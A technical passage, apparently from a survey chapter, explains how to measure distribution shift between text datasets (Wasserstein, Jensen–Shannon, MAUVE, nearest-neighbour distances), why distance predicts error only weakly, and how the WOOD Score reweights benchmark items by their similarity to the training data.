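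W₁ = min Σ γᵢⱼ d(uᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs i, j,

where d is the distance between two embeddings and γᵢⱼ is the share of the test set that moves from uᵢ to vⱼ. Each test item must send out a total share of 1/m, and each training item must receive 1/n. With one minus the cosine as d, a fresh sample with the same mix of recipes and football reports now has a distance of 0, while the stadium-food articles stay at 0.29.

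W₁ is an average, so it doesn't show whether all the texts move a little or a few move a lot. A variant, W₂, averages the squared distances and takes the square root. If every text moves by 0.1, W₁ and W₂ are both 0.10. If a tenth of the texts move by 1 and the rest do not move, W₁ is still 0.10, but W₂ is 0.32. W₂ is therefore the better choice for a user who worries about a small group of texts very unlike the training data.

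Small samples inflate Wasserstein distance. Two samples from the same source rarely contain identical texts, so the distance between them is almost always above zero. With n texts per sample and embeddings in d > 2 dimensions, this excess can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). At that rate, if the embeddings effectively vary in ten dimensions, halving the excess takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many texts. One remedy is to compute the distance between two separate samples of the training data, each as large as the test set, and use it as a baseline.

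Jensen–Shannon distance compares two lists of proportions, such as how often each word occurs in each dataset. If p and q are the two lists and m = (p + q)/2 is their average, then

JSD = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for datasets with no words in common. Suppose "battery" and "screen" each make up half of one dataset, and "battery" and "display" each make up half of another. The distance is 0.71, and it would still be 0.71 with "plot" in place of "display". Applied to words, the measure ignores both word order and similarity of meaning.

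Jensen–Shannon distance also comes out too high in small samples, because chance differences in word counts add to it. If a source used 10,000 distinct words equally often, two samples of 100,000 words each would have a distance of about 0.19. With a million words each, it would be about 0.06. Real vocabularies contain many rare words, so a user can't correct for this by subtracting these figures and needs a measured baseline instead.

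MAUVE applies a similar comparison to embeddings. Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. The program embeds the texts from both datasets, sorts them into clusters, and computes the share of each dataset that falls in each cluster. It then mixes these shares, p and q, as r = λp + (1 − λ)q, where λ runs from 0 to 1, and plots the point (exp(−c KL(q‖r)), exp(−c KL(p‖r))) for each mixture, where c is a fixed constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It is 1 when the shares are identical and close to 0 when the datasets have no clusters in common, so it measures similarity rather than distance.

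MAUVE ignores differences within a cluster and distances between clusters. With few clusters, it may group texts that differ in important ways. With many clusters and few texts, some clusters will contain texts from only one dataset by chance. Users therefore need thousands of texts from each dataset, and two MAUVE scores are comparable only if the sample sizes and settings match.

Wasserstein distance, Jensen–Shannon distance and MAUVE can all indicate a shift when the test data cover only part of the training data. The proxy A-distance, which depends on how well a classifier can tell the two datasets apart, can too. If a classifier trained on phone and book reviews later receives only phone reviews, all four measures would reflect the missing book reviews, although every test item may have close neighbours in the training set. The average nearest-neighbour distance would then stay low,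 which makes it more useful to someone worried about unfamiliar inputs.

### Choosing the encoder

All the embedding distances depend on the encoder. A team can use an independent encoder or take vectors from the hidden layers of the model it wants to assess. An independent encoder gives the same distances whichever model the team is assessing, but it may separate texts that the model handles in the same way. Vectors from the model's own layers should be more relevant to its behaviour, but they change when developers fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a particular task).

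Podolskiy and colleagues concluded in 2021 that fine-tuning consistently improves detection, but they had tested mainly requests with unfamiliar intents. Two 2023 papers found that the effect depends on the kind of shift.

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured distances on nine pairs of familiar and foreign datasets, using the original RoBERTa and versions fine-tuned in three ways. In eight pairs, the foreign texts came from a different dataset. In the ninth, both sets were news items from one collection, but the foreign items belonged to categories missing from the training data. Uppaal and colleagues reported FPR95, the share of foreign texts that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar texts.

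When the familiar texts were newsgroup posts and the foreign ones were sentence pairs for natural language inference, Mahalanobis distance gave an FPR95 of 0% with the original model and 24.8% with the best fine-tuned version. The original model was also better on the other seven pairs of different datasets. More fine-tuning made detection worse. For one of the three training methods, the AUROC on the sentence pairs fell from 95.5% after one pass through the training data to 91.9% after ten.

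On the unfamiliar news categories, the result was the opposite. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.55 to about 0.88, and that of nearest-neighbour distance from 0.82 to about 0.92. (The paper prints identical figures for two of the three training methods here, perhaps by mistake, but the third gave nearly the same result.) *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* also measured the angle between each news item and the nearest class centre. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar items was 0.14 degrees in the original model and 12.2 degrees after one pass of ordinary fine-tuning.

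Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, designed a more balanced test with the same model. Four of their eight pairs kept the task but changed the source, for example from one set of film reviews to another. The other four kept the source and held back some of the classes. The average AUROCs were:

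| Distance and encoder | New source, same task | New classes, same source |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, original model | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned model | 72.3% | 88.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, original model | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned model | 72.6% | 89.5% |

Changing the encoder made a difference of 11 to 21 percentage points, while changing the type of distance made a difference of less than 5.

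Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning discards features that are irrelevant to the task but help identify a text's source. One such feature is length, since IMDb reviews average 230 tokens and those in SST-2, another film-review dataset, average 19. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, its embeddings became less useful for predicting sentence length and for separating the two datasets. The fact that these declines happened together doesn't prove that one caused the other, but fine-tuning methods designed to preserve the original features reduced the damage, which supports the explanation.

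This explanation also makes the original model's near-perfect scores less impressive, because a difference in length doesn't necessarily make a sentiment classifier less accurate. Since users rarely know in advance which kind of shift to expect, Chen and colleagues also combined the two encoders. They computed Mahalanobis distance with each, rescaled both distances by their mean and standard deviation on familiar texts, and took the average. Across the eight pairs, this lowered FPR95 by an average of 8.1 points compared with the best earlier method.

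Later results with larger models are mixed. Barkley and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, without fine-tuning. On CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance with a single centre reached an AUROC of 0.903. The best result they list for the much smaller BERT, after further training without intent labels, is 0.821. When the familiar texts were SST-2 reviews and the foreign ones came from other datasets, the adapted BERT scored higher, with 0.981 against 0.951. The models differ in much besides size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Podolskiy and colleagues had reached 0.973 on CLINC150 with a BERT fine-tuned on the intent labels, so labels may help more than size, although the two teams may not have used exactly the same test items.

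*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that another team found fine-tuning on familiar data could improve detection with LLaMA models too. The choice of layer can also matter. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) found in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* that an early layer and a single neighbour worked best on program code.

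### Setting a threshold

To flag individual items, a user needs a threshold. The usual method requires only familiar data. The user computes each held-out item's distance from the training set and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these distances, which is the 950th smallest if there are 1,000 items. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the general rule that, for a chosen error rate α and n reference items, the threshold is the n(1 − α)th smallest distance.

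The held-out items must be separate from the training set, because a training item would be its own nearest neighbour at distance 0, which would make the threshold far too low. Near-copies shared between the two sets cause a milder version of the same problem. The held-out sample should be large. With only 100 items, the threshold depends on the few most distant ones, and the share of future familiar items above it could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Users should set a new threshold whenever they change the encoder, the value of k or the training set.

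This method controls how many familiar items the detector flags, but not how many foreign items it misses. *Trust The Typical*, a 2026 paper on safety filters for language models, tested nearest-neighbour distance on toxicity datasets. The AUROC was about 0.80 to 0.84, but the false positive rate at the 95% setting was typically above 80%. Papers differ on whether "positive" means familiar or foreign, which can change this rate. For one of Podolskiy and colleagues' weaker detectors on CLINC150, it was 27.8% with familiar requests as the positive class and 16.4% with foreign ones.

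Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if foreign items are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 daily messages are foreign, and its detector catches 80 of them at a 95% threshold. The detector also flags about 495 of the 9,900 familiar messages, so only 14% of the flagged messages are foreign. The company may prefer a higher threshold, even though it would miss more foreign messages.

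### Searching a large training set

Finding exact nearest neighbours means comparing each test item with every training item. For a billion training texts with 384-dimensional embeddings, this takes 384 billion multiplications per test item, and the embeddings occupy about 1.5 terabytes at four bytes per number.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of these comparisons. One common method sorts the training embeddings into clusters in advance. If there are 30,000 clusters of about 33,000 embeddings each, the program compares the test item with every cluster centre, then searches only the ten nearest clusters. This takes about 360,000 comparisons instead of a billion. Another method links each embedding to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the test item. Many programs also compress the embeddings to save memory.

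An approximate search may miss the true nearest neighbour when that neighbour lies just across a cluster boundary. The program then returns a more distant item, so the test item seems farther from the training set than it is. Users should run the same approximate search on the held-out items when they set the threshold, so that the error affects both the held-out and test items.

A random sample of the training set may be enough. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues reduced the training data to 1% and k from 1,000 to 10, and the average AUROC fell only from 90.9% to 90.6%. Sampling works when the training set has many similar examples of each kind of item. It would not work for finding copies of test questions, because a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including any particular copy.

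## When distance should predict error, and when it cannot

None of the distances described so far uses the correct answers to the test items. A distance can therefore predict error only if the model's loss (a penalty for each answer, such as 1 if wrong and 0 if right) changes little between similar texts. In that case, error is guaranteed to be low on test texts close to training texts that the model handles well, but it could be almost anything on texts far from them.

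### The smoothness assumption and two bounds

Let r(x) be a model's expected loss on text x, averaged over the answers x could have. If annotators would call a review positive 90% of the time and the model labels it positive, r(x) = 0.1. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between the embeddings of two texts. The assumption is that, for some number L and every pair of texts,

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L d(x, x′).

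Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. L is the maximum rate at which expected loss changes with distance, so if L = 2, two texts 0.1 apart can differ in expected loss by at most 0.2.

A bound for single items follows at once. If x is a test item and x′ is its nearest training item, then

r(x) ≤ r(x′) + L d(x, x′).

If the expected loss at the neighbour is 0.05, L = 2 and the distance is 0.1, the expected loss at the test item is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25. The same inequality holds for each of the k nearest training items, so averaging over them gives a bound that depends on their mean distance from the test item. This bound is the theoretical reason for using mean distance as a warning of error.

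The loss r(x′) can differ from the loss that developers record during training. If a model has memorised a mislabelled review, its recorded loss on that review is 0, but its expected loss against the answers people would normally give is close to 1. Held-out items from the training source give a fairer estimate of the loss in a neighbourhood than the training items do.

The bound for whole datasets uses Wasserstein distance, W₁, which moves a share γᵢⱼ of the test set from test text uᵢ to training text vⱼ at the lowest total cost. Let R_test and R_train be the averages of r over the two sets of texts. Since each test text sends out an equal share and each training text receives an equal share,

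R_test − R_train = Σ γᵢⱼ [r(uᵢ) − r(vⱼ)] ≤ L Σ γᵢⱼ d(uᵢ, vⱼ).

This holds for every way of moving the texts, including the one that makes the last sum smallest, and that smallest value is W₁. The same argument with the two datasets swapped limits how far the loss can fall, so |R_test − R_train| ≤ L W₁. If L = 2 and W₁ = 0.05, a model with an average error of 8% on texts from the training source has an average error of at most 18% on the test set.

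Both bounds use the same function r for training and test texts, so they hold under covariate shift but not under concept shift. If the review site described earlier moves its cut-off for three-star reviews, which make up 20% of both datasets, a classifier that was perfect under the old rule will get 20% of the test reviews wrong, even if W₁ is 0.

The distance d should also be the straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1, not the cosine distance. Two embeddings 60 degrees apart have a cosine distance of 0.5, but if we divide the path between them into a hundred equal steps, the cosine distances of the steps add up to only about 0.005. If there were texts at all of these steps, the assumption would allow the loss to change by only about 0.005L between the two embeddings, and this limit would shrink to zero as the steps got smaller. The choice of distance matters more for the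 proof than in practice, because both distances rank neighbours identically.

### Why the bounds are weak

Nobody knows L in advance. A team would have to estimate it by measuring the loss on many pairs of texts, which requires correct answers for those texts. The largest ratio of the difference in loss to the distance between two texts in the sample would only give a lower bound on L.

Negation shows how large L can be. Suppose a negated sentence, like the battery complaint discussed earlier, lies 0.05 from its nearest training item, and the loss jumps from 0 to 1 between them. Then L is at least 1/0.05 = 20. For any other test item whose nearest neighbour has a loss of 0, the bound is at least 20 times the distance, which reaches 1 at a distance of 0.05. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound gives no information about items further away than that, which include nearly everything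 a user would want to know about. For example, Adeola's faithful rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to their originals, and two texts with that similarity are 0.58 apart in a straight line.

One pair of sentences can determine L even when the loss changes gently almost everywhere else. A user could instead measure the share of held-out items the model gets wrong at each distance, but this curve may not carry over to another source. Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each text stays the same, but the kinds of text found at a given distance can change. A film review that is unusually far from other film reviews may be sarcastic or half in another language, and the model may get many such reviews wrong. A restaurant review at the same distance may be ordinary except that it mentions food.

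The bounds also allow a distant item to be easy. Smoothness limits the change in loss in both directions, so r(x) lies between r(x′) − L d(x, x′) and r(x′) + L d(x, x′). With L = 2 and a loss of 0.05 at the neighbour, the expected loss is between 0 and 0.25 for an item at distance 0.1, and between 0 and 0.85 for an item at distance 0.4. The greater distance raises only the upper limit, so it makes the model's behaviour on a text more uncertain without implying that the model is likely to be wrong.

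There is still some reason to expect error to rise with distance on average. Training pushes the loss on the training items close to 0, so the loss on more distant text can hardly be lower. How fast it rises with distance, and for which kinds of text, depends on the model, the task and the encoder.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't require a smooth loss. It concerns classifiers with two possible answers, and it replaces smoothness with a limit on the kinds of classifier a developer might use. Let H be that class, for example all classifiers that add up a weight for each word. Let ε_S(h) be the error of classifier h on the source of the training data, and ε_T(h) its error on the target, where the developer wants to use it. Then for every h in H,

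ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error, ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′), of any single classifier h′ in H.

The proof takes three steps. Call the best joint classifier h*.

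1. When h is wrong on a target text, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. When h and h* disagree on a source text, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

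Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ. For example, suppose h has 5% error on the source, half the divergence is 0.12, and h* has 2% error on the source and 4% on the target. Then h has at most 5 + 12 + 6 = 23% error on the target.

This divergence has an advantage over Wasserstein distance because it ignores differences that cannot affect the classifiers in H. If none of them uses punctuation, a change in punctuation does not increase the divergence. To approximate it, Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If its error rate on an equal mix of the two is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). This is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates the texts perfectly.

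The bound was tested on Amazon reviews, with apparel as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as possible sources. The bound's numerical value was useless because, for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. The estimate can only be too low, since computing the true divergence is intractable for these classifiers. The ranking of sources by distance was more useful, because training on more distant products led to higher error on apparel.

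A guarantee from a finite sample needs another term for sampling error. For a classifier with 1,600 word features, as in this experiment, and 5,000 unlabelled texts from each source, this term is about 9.7. Reducing it to 0.1 would require around 100 million texts from each source.

### Why nobody can estimate the last term without labels

A team can estimate the source error from held-out data and use unlabelled texts to approximate the divergence. But λ includes an error on the target, which the team can't measure without correct answers for target texts.

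No method that uses only the source data and the unlabelled target texts can avoid this problem. Two worlds could have identical source data and target texts but opposite correct answers for every target text. A classifier with a target error of 4% in one world would have a target error of 96% in the other. A method limited to these data must give the same estimate of the target error in both worlds, so it must be badly wrong in at least one. If the source and target texts also have the same distribution and the answers are reversed between them, each classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ = 1 although the divergence is 0.

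Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to reuse a classifier from another source. They treat λ as negligible for product reviews, because one classifier that gives positive weights to words of praise and negative weights to words of complaint should work for every product. This is a reasonable judgement about how people write reviews, but the unlabelled texts don't confirm it.

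Covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee a small λ either. "Unpredictable" is usually praise for a film's plot and a complaint about a car's steering. The correct label for each full review may stay the same, but a classifier that gives each word a fixed weight can't treat the word correctly in both kinds of review. A more flexible class of classifiers could take the context into account and reduce λ, but it would also contain more pairs of classifiers that disagree, so the divergence might grow.

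If the classifier works on embeddings, λ also depends on the encoder. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, studied encoders trained to make source and target data look alike. In their artificial example, a very flexible encoder reduces the divergence to 0 by lining up each source class with the opposite target class, so a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target item. General sentence encoders aren't trained this way, so such an extreme case is unlikely with them. But a milder version occurs whenever an encoder gives nearly the same vector to a sentence and its negation. The distance is then short because the encoder has discarded the information the task depends on.

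Any estimate of error without target labels must rely on an assumption instead. Chuang and colleagues compare the classifier with other models that they expect to do well on the target, and treat disagreement as a sign of error. This works only if those other models are accurate on the target, and checking that also requires target labels.

### Three kinds of failure

Distance and error come apart in three main ways.

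A model can get an item wrong even when the item is close to the training data. People often create such items by making a small edit that reverses the correct answer, such as adding a negation. These errors also occur when a model has learned a shortcut, such as treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. A new pair in which the sentence with "not" does follow from the other may closely resemble the contradictions in the training data. The word "not" both makes the pair similar to those examples and causes the error, so the short distance is falsely reassuring. An encoder that separates texts with different answers would help, but the developer has to know which differences change the answer.

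Other items are far from the training data but classified correctly. A classifier trained on formal film reviews may still correctly treat "delicious" as praise in a chatty restaurant review. The encoder places the review far from the training data because its topic and style differ, but those differences don't affect the answer. If a company sends distant items to a human reader, items like this waste the reader's time, while the reader never sees misclassified items that are close to the training data.

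Finally, some items are hard at any distance. If annotators agree on the label of some kind of comment only 80% of the time, a classifier will disagree with at least a fifth of the individual labels, even on exact copies of training comments. A model may also get most new four-digit multiplications wrong after training on thousands of others. In the item-level bound, this difficulty appears in r(x′), the loss at the neighbour, which distance does not measure. This problem is the easiest of the three to reduce, because a user can measure the error on held-out items from the same neighbourhood and add it to the prediction.

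### Background and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He made an early attempt to separate some of these cases in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They assume that a text has semantic features, which are related to the correct answer, and background features, which are not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. A shift from film reviews to book reviews mostly changes the background features. A semantic shift, such as the arrival of texts from new classes, changes the semantic features.

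Their simulation contains a pure case of "far but right". Each item has 200 coordinates. The average is 1 for one class and −1 for the other in the 40 semantic coordinates, and 0 for both classes in the 160 background coordinates. The best classifier adds up the semantic coordinates and ignores the rest. Adding 1 to every background coordinate moves each item by √160, or about 12.6, which is equal to the distance between the centres of the two classes, 2√40. The classifier still gives every item the same answer with the same confidence.

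The simulation compared confidence with an item's probability under the training distribution. Confidence could not detect background shifts of any size, while the probability could. Confidence did better under large semantic shifts, probably because random variation in the 160 unchanged coordinates partly hides a change in the other 40.

For real texts, Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on the familiar data, then took confidence from RoBERTa and measured unfamiliarity by perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of a text, so it is high when the text is hard to predict. People use it for the same purpose as embedding distance. Both models had little more than 100 million parameters, so the figures below are mainly of historical interest.

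Confidence detected foreign texts better than perplexity did when those texts came from new classes. With five news categories as the familiar data and 36 others as the foreign data, confidence reached an AUROC of 78.9%, compared with 60.2% for perplexity. On Wikipedia entries, confidence reached 88.8% and perplexity 75.4%.

For background shift, they used three sets of reviews and three datasets for natural language inference (SNLI, MNLI and RTE), which gives twelve pairs. Perplexity was better at detecting the new source in eleven of them. They also reported how the classifier's accuracy changed, and these are half of the pairs:

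| Training data | New data | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 |
| IMDb (films) | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | −9.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 |

The first and third rows have almost the same AUROC for perplexity, but accuracy rose slightly in one and fell by over 9 points in the other. Across all twelve pairs, the Pearson correlation between AUROC and the fall in accuracy is only about 0.29 for perplexity, compared with about 0.75 for confidence. Confidence tracked the fall in accuracy better even though it was worse at detecting a new source. Arora and colleagues explain that a classifier that does well on new texts is also confident about them, so its confidence can't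 be used to distinguish them from familiar ones. Twelve overlapping pairs are weak evidence, and an AUROC close to 100% can't rise much further when a shift gets larger, which may hide part of perplexity's relationship with accuracy.

They also tested both measures on datasets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in models. In one, annotators had made minimal edits to IMDb reviews that changed the correct label. Perplexity separated the edited reviews from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 53.5%, close to guessing, and confidence reached 63.7%.

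For inference, perplexity sometimes did worse than chance. One set contains pairs of nearly identical sentences that contradict each other because of an antonym. Perplexity had an AUROC of 4.5% on this set, so it ranked an ordinary MNLI item as more unfamiliar than an antonym item over 95% of the time. GPT-2 assigns high probability to a second sentence that nearly repeats the first. Repetition also explains the AUROC of 19.6% on items with "and true is true" added five times. Confidence had an AUROC between 51% and 62% on both of these sets and on three others with added phrases or spelling errors.

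Dividing features into background and semantic is a simplification, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. The division also depends on the task. The word "battery" is background for a classifier that separates praise from complaint, but semantic for one that sorts reviews by product. It is therefore impossible to tell from the text alone whether a shift is of the harmless kind.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

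Li and colleagues object more generally that neither feature distance nor low confidence establishes whether an item comes from a different source, which is what a detector is supposed to do. Distance in a classifier's features shows only whether the item has unusual features, and low confidence shows only that the classifier can't clearly assign the item to one of the classes it was trained on. In their view, no adjustment to the scores can fix this. The conference version of the paper, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), makes this objection about supervised classifiers in particular.

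Most of their evidence comes from images. They trained a linear "oracle" on the features of both familiar and foreign images, and it still mistook some for the other kind. They call these errors irreducible, since a classifier's features may not capture what makes the foreign images different. The term is a little strong, because an oracle with a limited design may not be the best possible detector. In the news test by Arora and colleagues, for example, an oracle that used word counts reached an AUROC of 72.0%, below the 78.9% for plain confidence.

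Their second finding matters more for text similarity. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a given foreign dataset from the familiar one raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others. Users can't choose the right directions if they don't yet know what the foreign data will look like. An independent text encoder may record differences that a classifier discards, but it has the same problem, since its dimensions also reflect length, topic, style and much else. The unknown L in the smoothness bounds is a version of this problem, because the user doesn't know in which directions the loss changes quickly.

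By Bayes' rule, the odds that x comes from a foreign source depend on x's probability under that source divided by its probability under the training source. Every unfamiliarity score uses only the second probability. In an example from Li and colleagues, the familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the foreign data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −3 and 3 are equally far from the familiar centre, but the ratio of the two probabilities is e^(2x − 2), which is about 55 at x = 3 and 0.0003 at x = −3. The point at 3 is therefore very probably foreign, while the one at −3 is almost certainly an unusual familiar point.

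They include one language test, which used a BART model trained for inference on MNLI. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI items also accepted about 95% of SNLI items, as a random score would. Confidence clearly failed to detect the source, but it may not have failed to detect errors, since SNLI poses the same task. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, a RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on SNLI.

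Balachandran (2026) offers a partial reply in *Decodable but Not Detectable* by attributing some reported failures to faulty tests. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 when memos were the foreign class, far worse than guessing. But the classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data contained them, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance rose from 0.634 to 0.924.

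But corrected tests did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. When posts about Mac hardware were the foreign class in a set of newsgroup messages, every detector given only familiar data scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear classifier given the source labels scored 0.88. Balachandran therefore presents the work as complementary to theirs.

A better reply is that many users have more information than the argument assumes. The detectors that Li and colleagues criticise use only the training data and score one item at a time. A company that has collected a thousand new messages has a sample from the second source, so it can train a classifier to separate old texts from new ones, as Ben-David and colleagues did. The classifier estimates the ratio of probabilities directly. In the twelve background shifts that Arora and colleagues studied, an oracle of this kind had AUROCs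 between 96.7% and 100%.

Someone who wants to predict errors may still gain little from this, as the earlier example of IMDb and Yelp reviews showed.

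## Weighting benchmark items by their similarity to the training data

Benchmarks come with correct answers, so a model's error can be measured directly, and distance from the training data can instead help decide how much each answer should count. Ordinary accuracy counts all items equally, so a model can reach the top of a leaderboard (a public ranking of models by benchmark score) mainly by doing well on items that resemble its training data. *Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed the WOOD Score, for Weighting Out of Distribution, which gives more weight to the items that are least like the training data.

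### The case for weighting

Mishra and colleagues gave four objections to the usual practice of testing a model on a second dataset from a different distribution. Finding a suitable dataset for every benchmark takes work. No clear boundary separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution data. Developers compete on the main score, so a separate test measures generalization without encouraging it. The main score also still overstates what models can do.

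Mishra and Arunkumar proposed using low semantic textual similarity (STS) between test and training data to identify out-of-distribution items. Since every item gets a graded score, the least similar items in an existing test set can serve as the out-of-distribution data, and a model has to get them right to lead the ranking. They give the example of a digital assistant whose developers trained it on clear questions such as "where is the nearest restaurant", while its users also say "I'm hungry". They don't recommend the weights for every purpose, and consider plain accuracy sufficient for a factory robot that rarely meets unfamiliar inputs.

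The evidence in the 2020 paper came from ten sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and tested on both SST-2 and the longer IMDb reviews. One used word counts. Six used word2vec or GloVe word vectors, which were either averaged or fed into an LSTM or CNN neural network. The other three were the pretrained transformers BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. As similarity to the training data fell, the models made more errors and became less confident in their correct answers. They also became more confident in their wrong answers, so confidence alone would have been a poor way to detect those errors. Mishra and colleagues acknowledged that the pattern was not always steady from one level of similarity to the next.

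### How the score works

The calculation has four steps.

1. Compute the similarity between a test item and every training item.
2. Average the highest of these similarities, for example those with the most similar 25% of the training items. Call the average B.
3. Turn B into a weight W. One option is W = a/B, where a is a constant. Another is to sort the test items into bins by B and give each bin a fixed weight, such as 1 for the most similar third, 2 for the middle third and 3 for the least similar third.
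4. Add K × W over all test items, where K is a reward d for a correct answer and a penalty e for a wrong one, then divide by the highest possible total.

In the version by Mishra and Arunkumar, this gives

score = 100 × Σ K W / Σ d W.

The usual settings are d = 1 and e = −1, so a model that gets everything wrong scores −100. The constant a cancels out. The simpler 2020 version was A₁ + 2A₂ + 3A₃, where A₁ is the accuracy on the most similar items and A₃ the accuracy on the least similar, with no penalty for wrong answers.

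Suppose there are four training items and four test items, and models X and Y each get three test items right. If we average over the top half of the training items and use W = 1/B, the weights are:

| Test item | Similarities to training items | B | W | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | right | right |
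| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | right | right |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | wrong | right |

Both models have an accuracy of 75%. Model X earns 1.25 + 1.25 + 2 − 2 = 2.5 out of a possible 6.5, which is a score of 38. Model Y earns −1.25 + 1.25 + 2 + 2 = 4, which is a score of 62. Y scores higher because its one mistake is on an item that resembles the training data.

If we average over the whole training set instead, B becomes 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and item 1 now counts as less familiar than item 4. X then scores 56 and Y scores 44, so the ranking reverses even though the models' answers are the same.

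The penalty for wrong answers has a large effect even without similarity weighting. With equal weights, both models would score 50 despite being 75% accurate, because each wrong answer cancels out a right one. In general, when d = 1 and e = −1, the score is twice the weighted accuracy minus 100. For example, a model with accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85% on three equal bins has an overall accuracy of 90%. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 reduce this to 88.3%, and the penalty then reduces it to 76.7, so most of the fall comes from the penalty. The penalty can't change the ranking, because it converts every model's weighted accuracy in the same way.

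### What happened to the leaderboard

Mishra and Arunkumar tested the same ten models in 2021, again with SST-2 as the training data. They tried from two to seven bins and several sets of weights. Their main results are for IMDb with seven equal bins and the top 25% of training items. Nine of the ten models changed rank, and the weighted scores were 15% lower than accuracy. They concluded that accuracy overstates performance and ranks models wrongly.

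The lower scores are weak evidence of overstatement, because the scoring penalized wrong answers as much as it rewarded correct ones. A model with 85% accuracy would lose 15 points from the penalty alone.

The changes in rank are more interesting, but they were smaller than "nine of ten" suggests. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 37 kept their order. The same four models stayed at the top, and most of the changes were among them or between close neighbours further down. Mishra and Arunkumar do not report whether the differences between those four were larger than chance would produce.

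One of the four was the CNN with word2vec vectors, a much simpler model than the transformers. It beat them in five of the seven bins and in the overall WOOD Score. Mishra and Arunkumar explain that the transformers failed on the dissimilar items, which carry the most weight. The result is surprising because they took their list of models from *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, a study by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The three transformers did have the three highest plain accuracies on IMDb.

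The CNN's lead also depended on how the items were weighted. The paper's appendix ranks the models separately for each number of bins. RoBERTa-large comes first with two bins, BERT-base comes first with three to seven, and the CNN comes first only in a column headed "overall score", which the paper doesn't clearly define. All ten models are now old, so their order is mainly useful for showing how sensitive the method is.

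Mishra and Arunkumar report that the rankings were the same under all their weighting schemes. This is partly because schemes that differ only in the reward and the penalty must give the same ranking, for the algebraic reason given above.

The models' ranking changed more from bin to bin when similarity was averaged over a smaller share of the training items. Averages over the whole training set tend towards 0.5, so with W = 1/B all weights would be close to 2, and the score would measure little except accuracy. With equal bins, the weights stay just as far apart even when the averages are close, so an item at 0.499 could count three times as much as one at 0.501.

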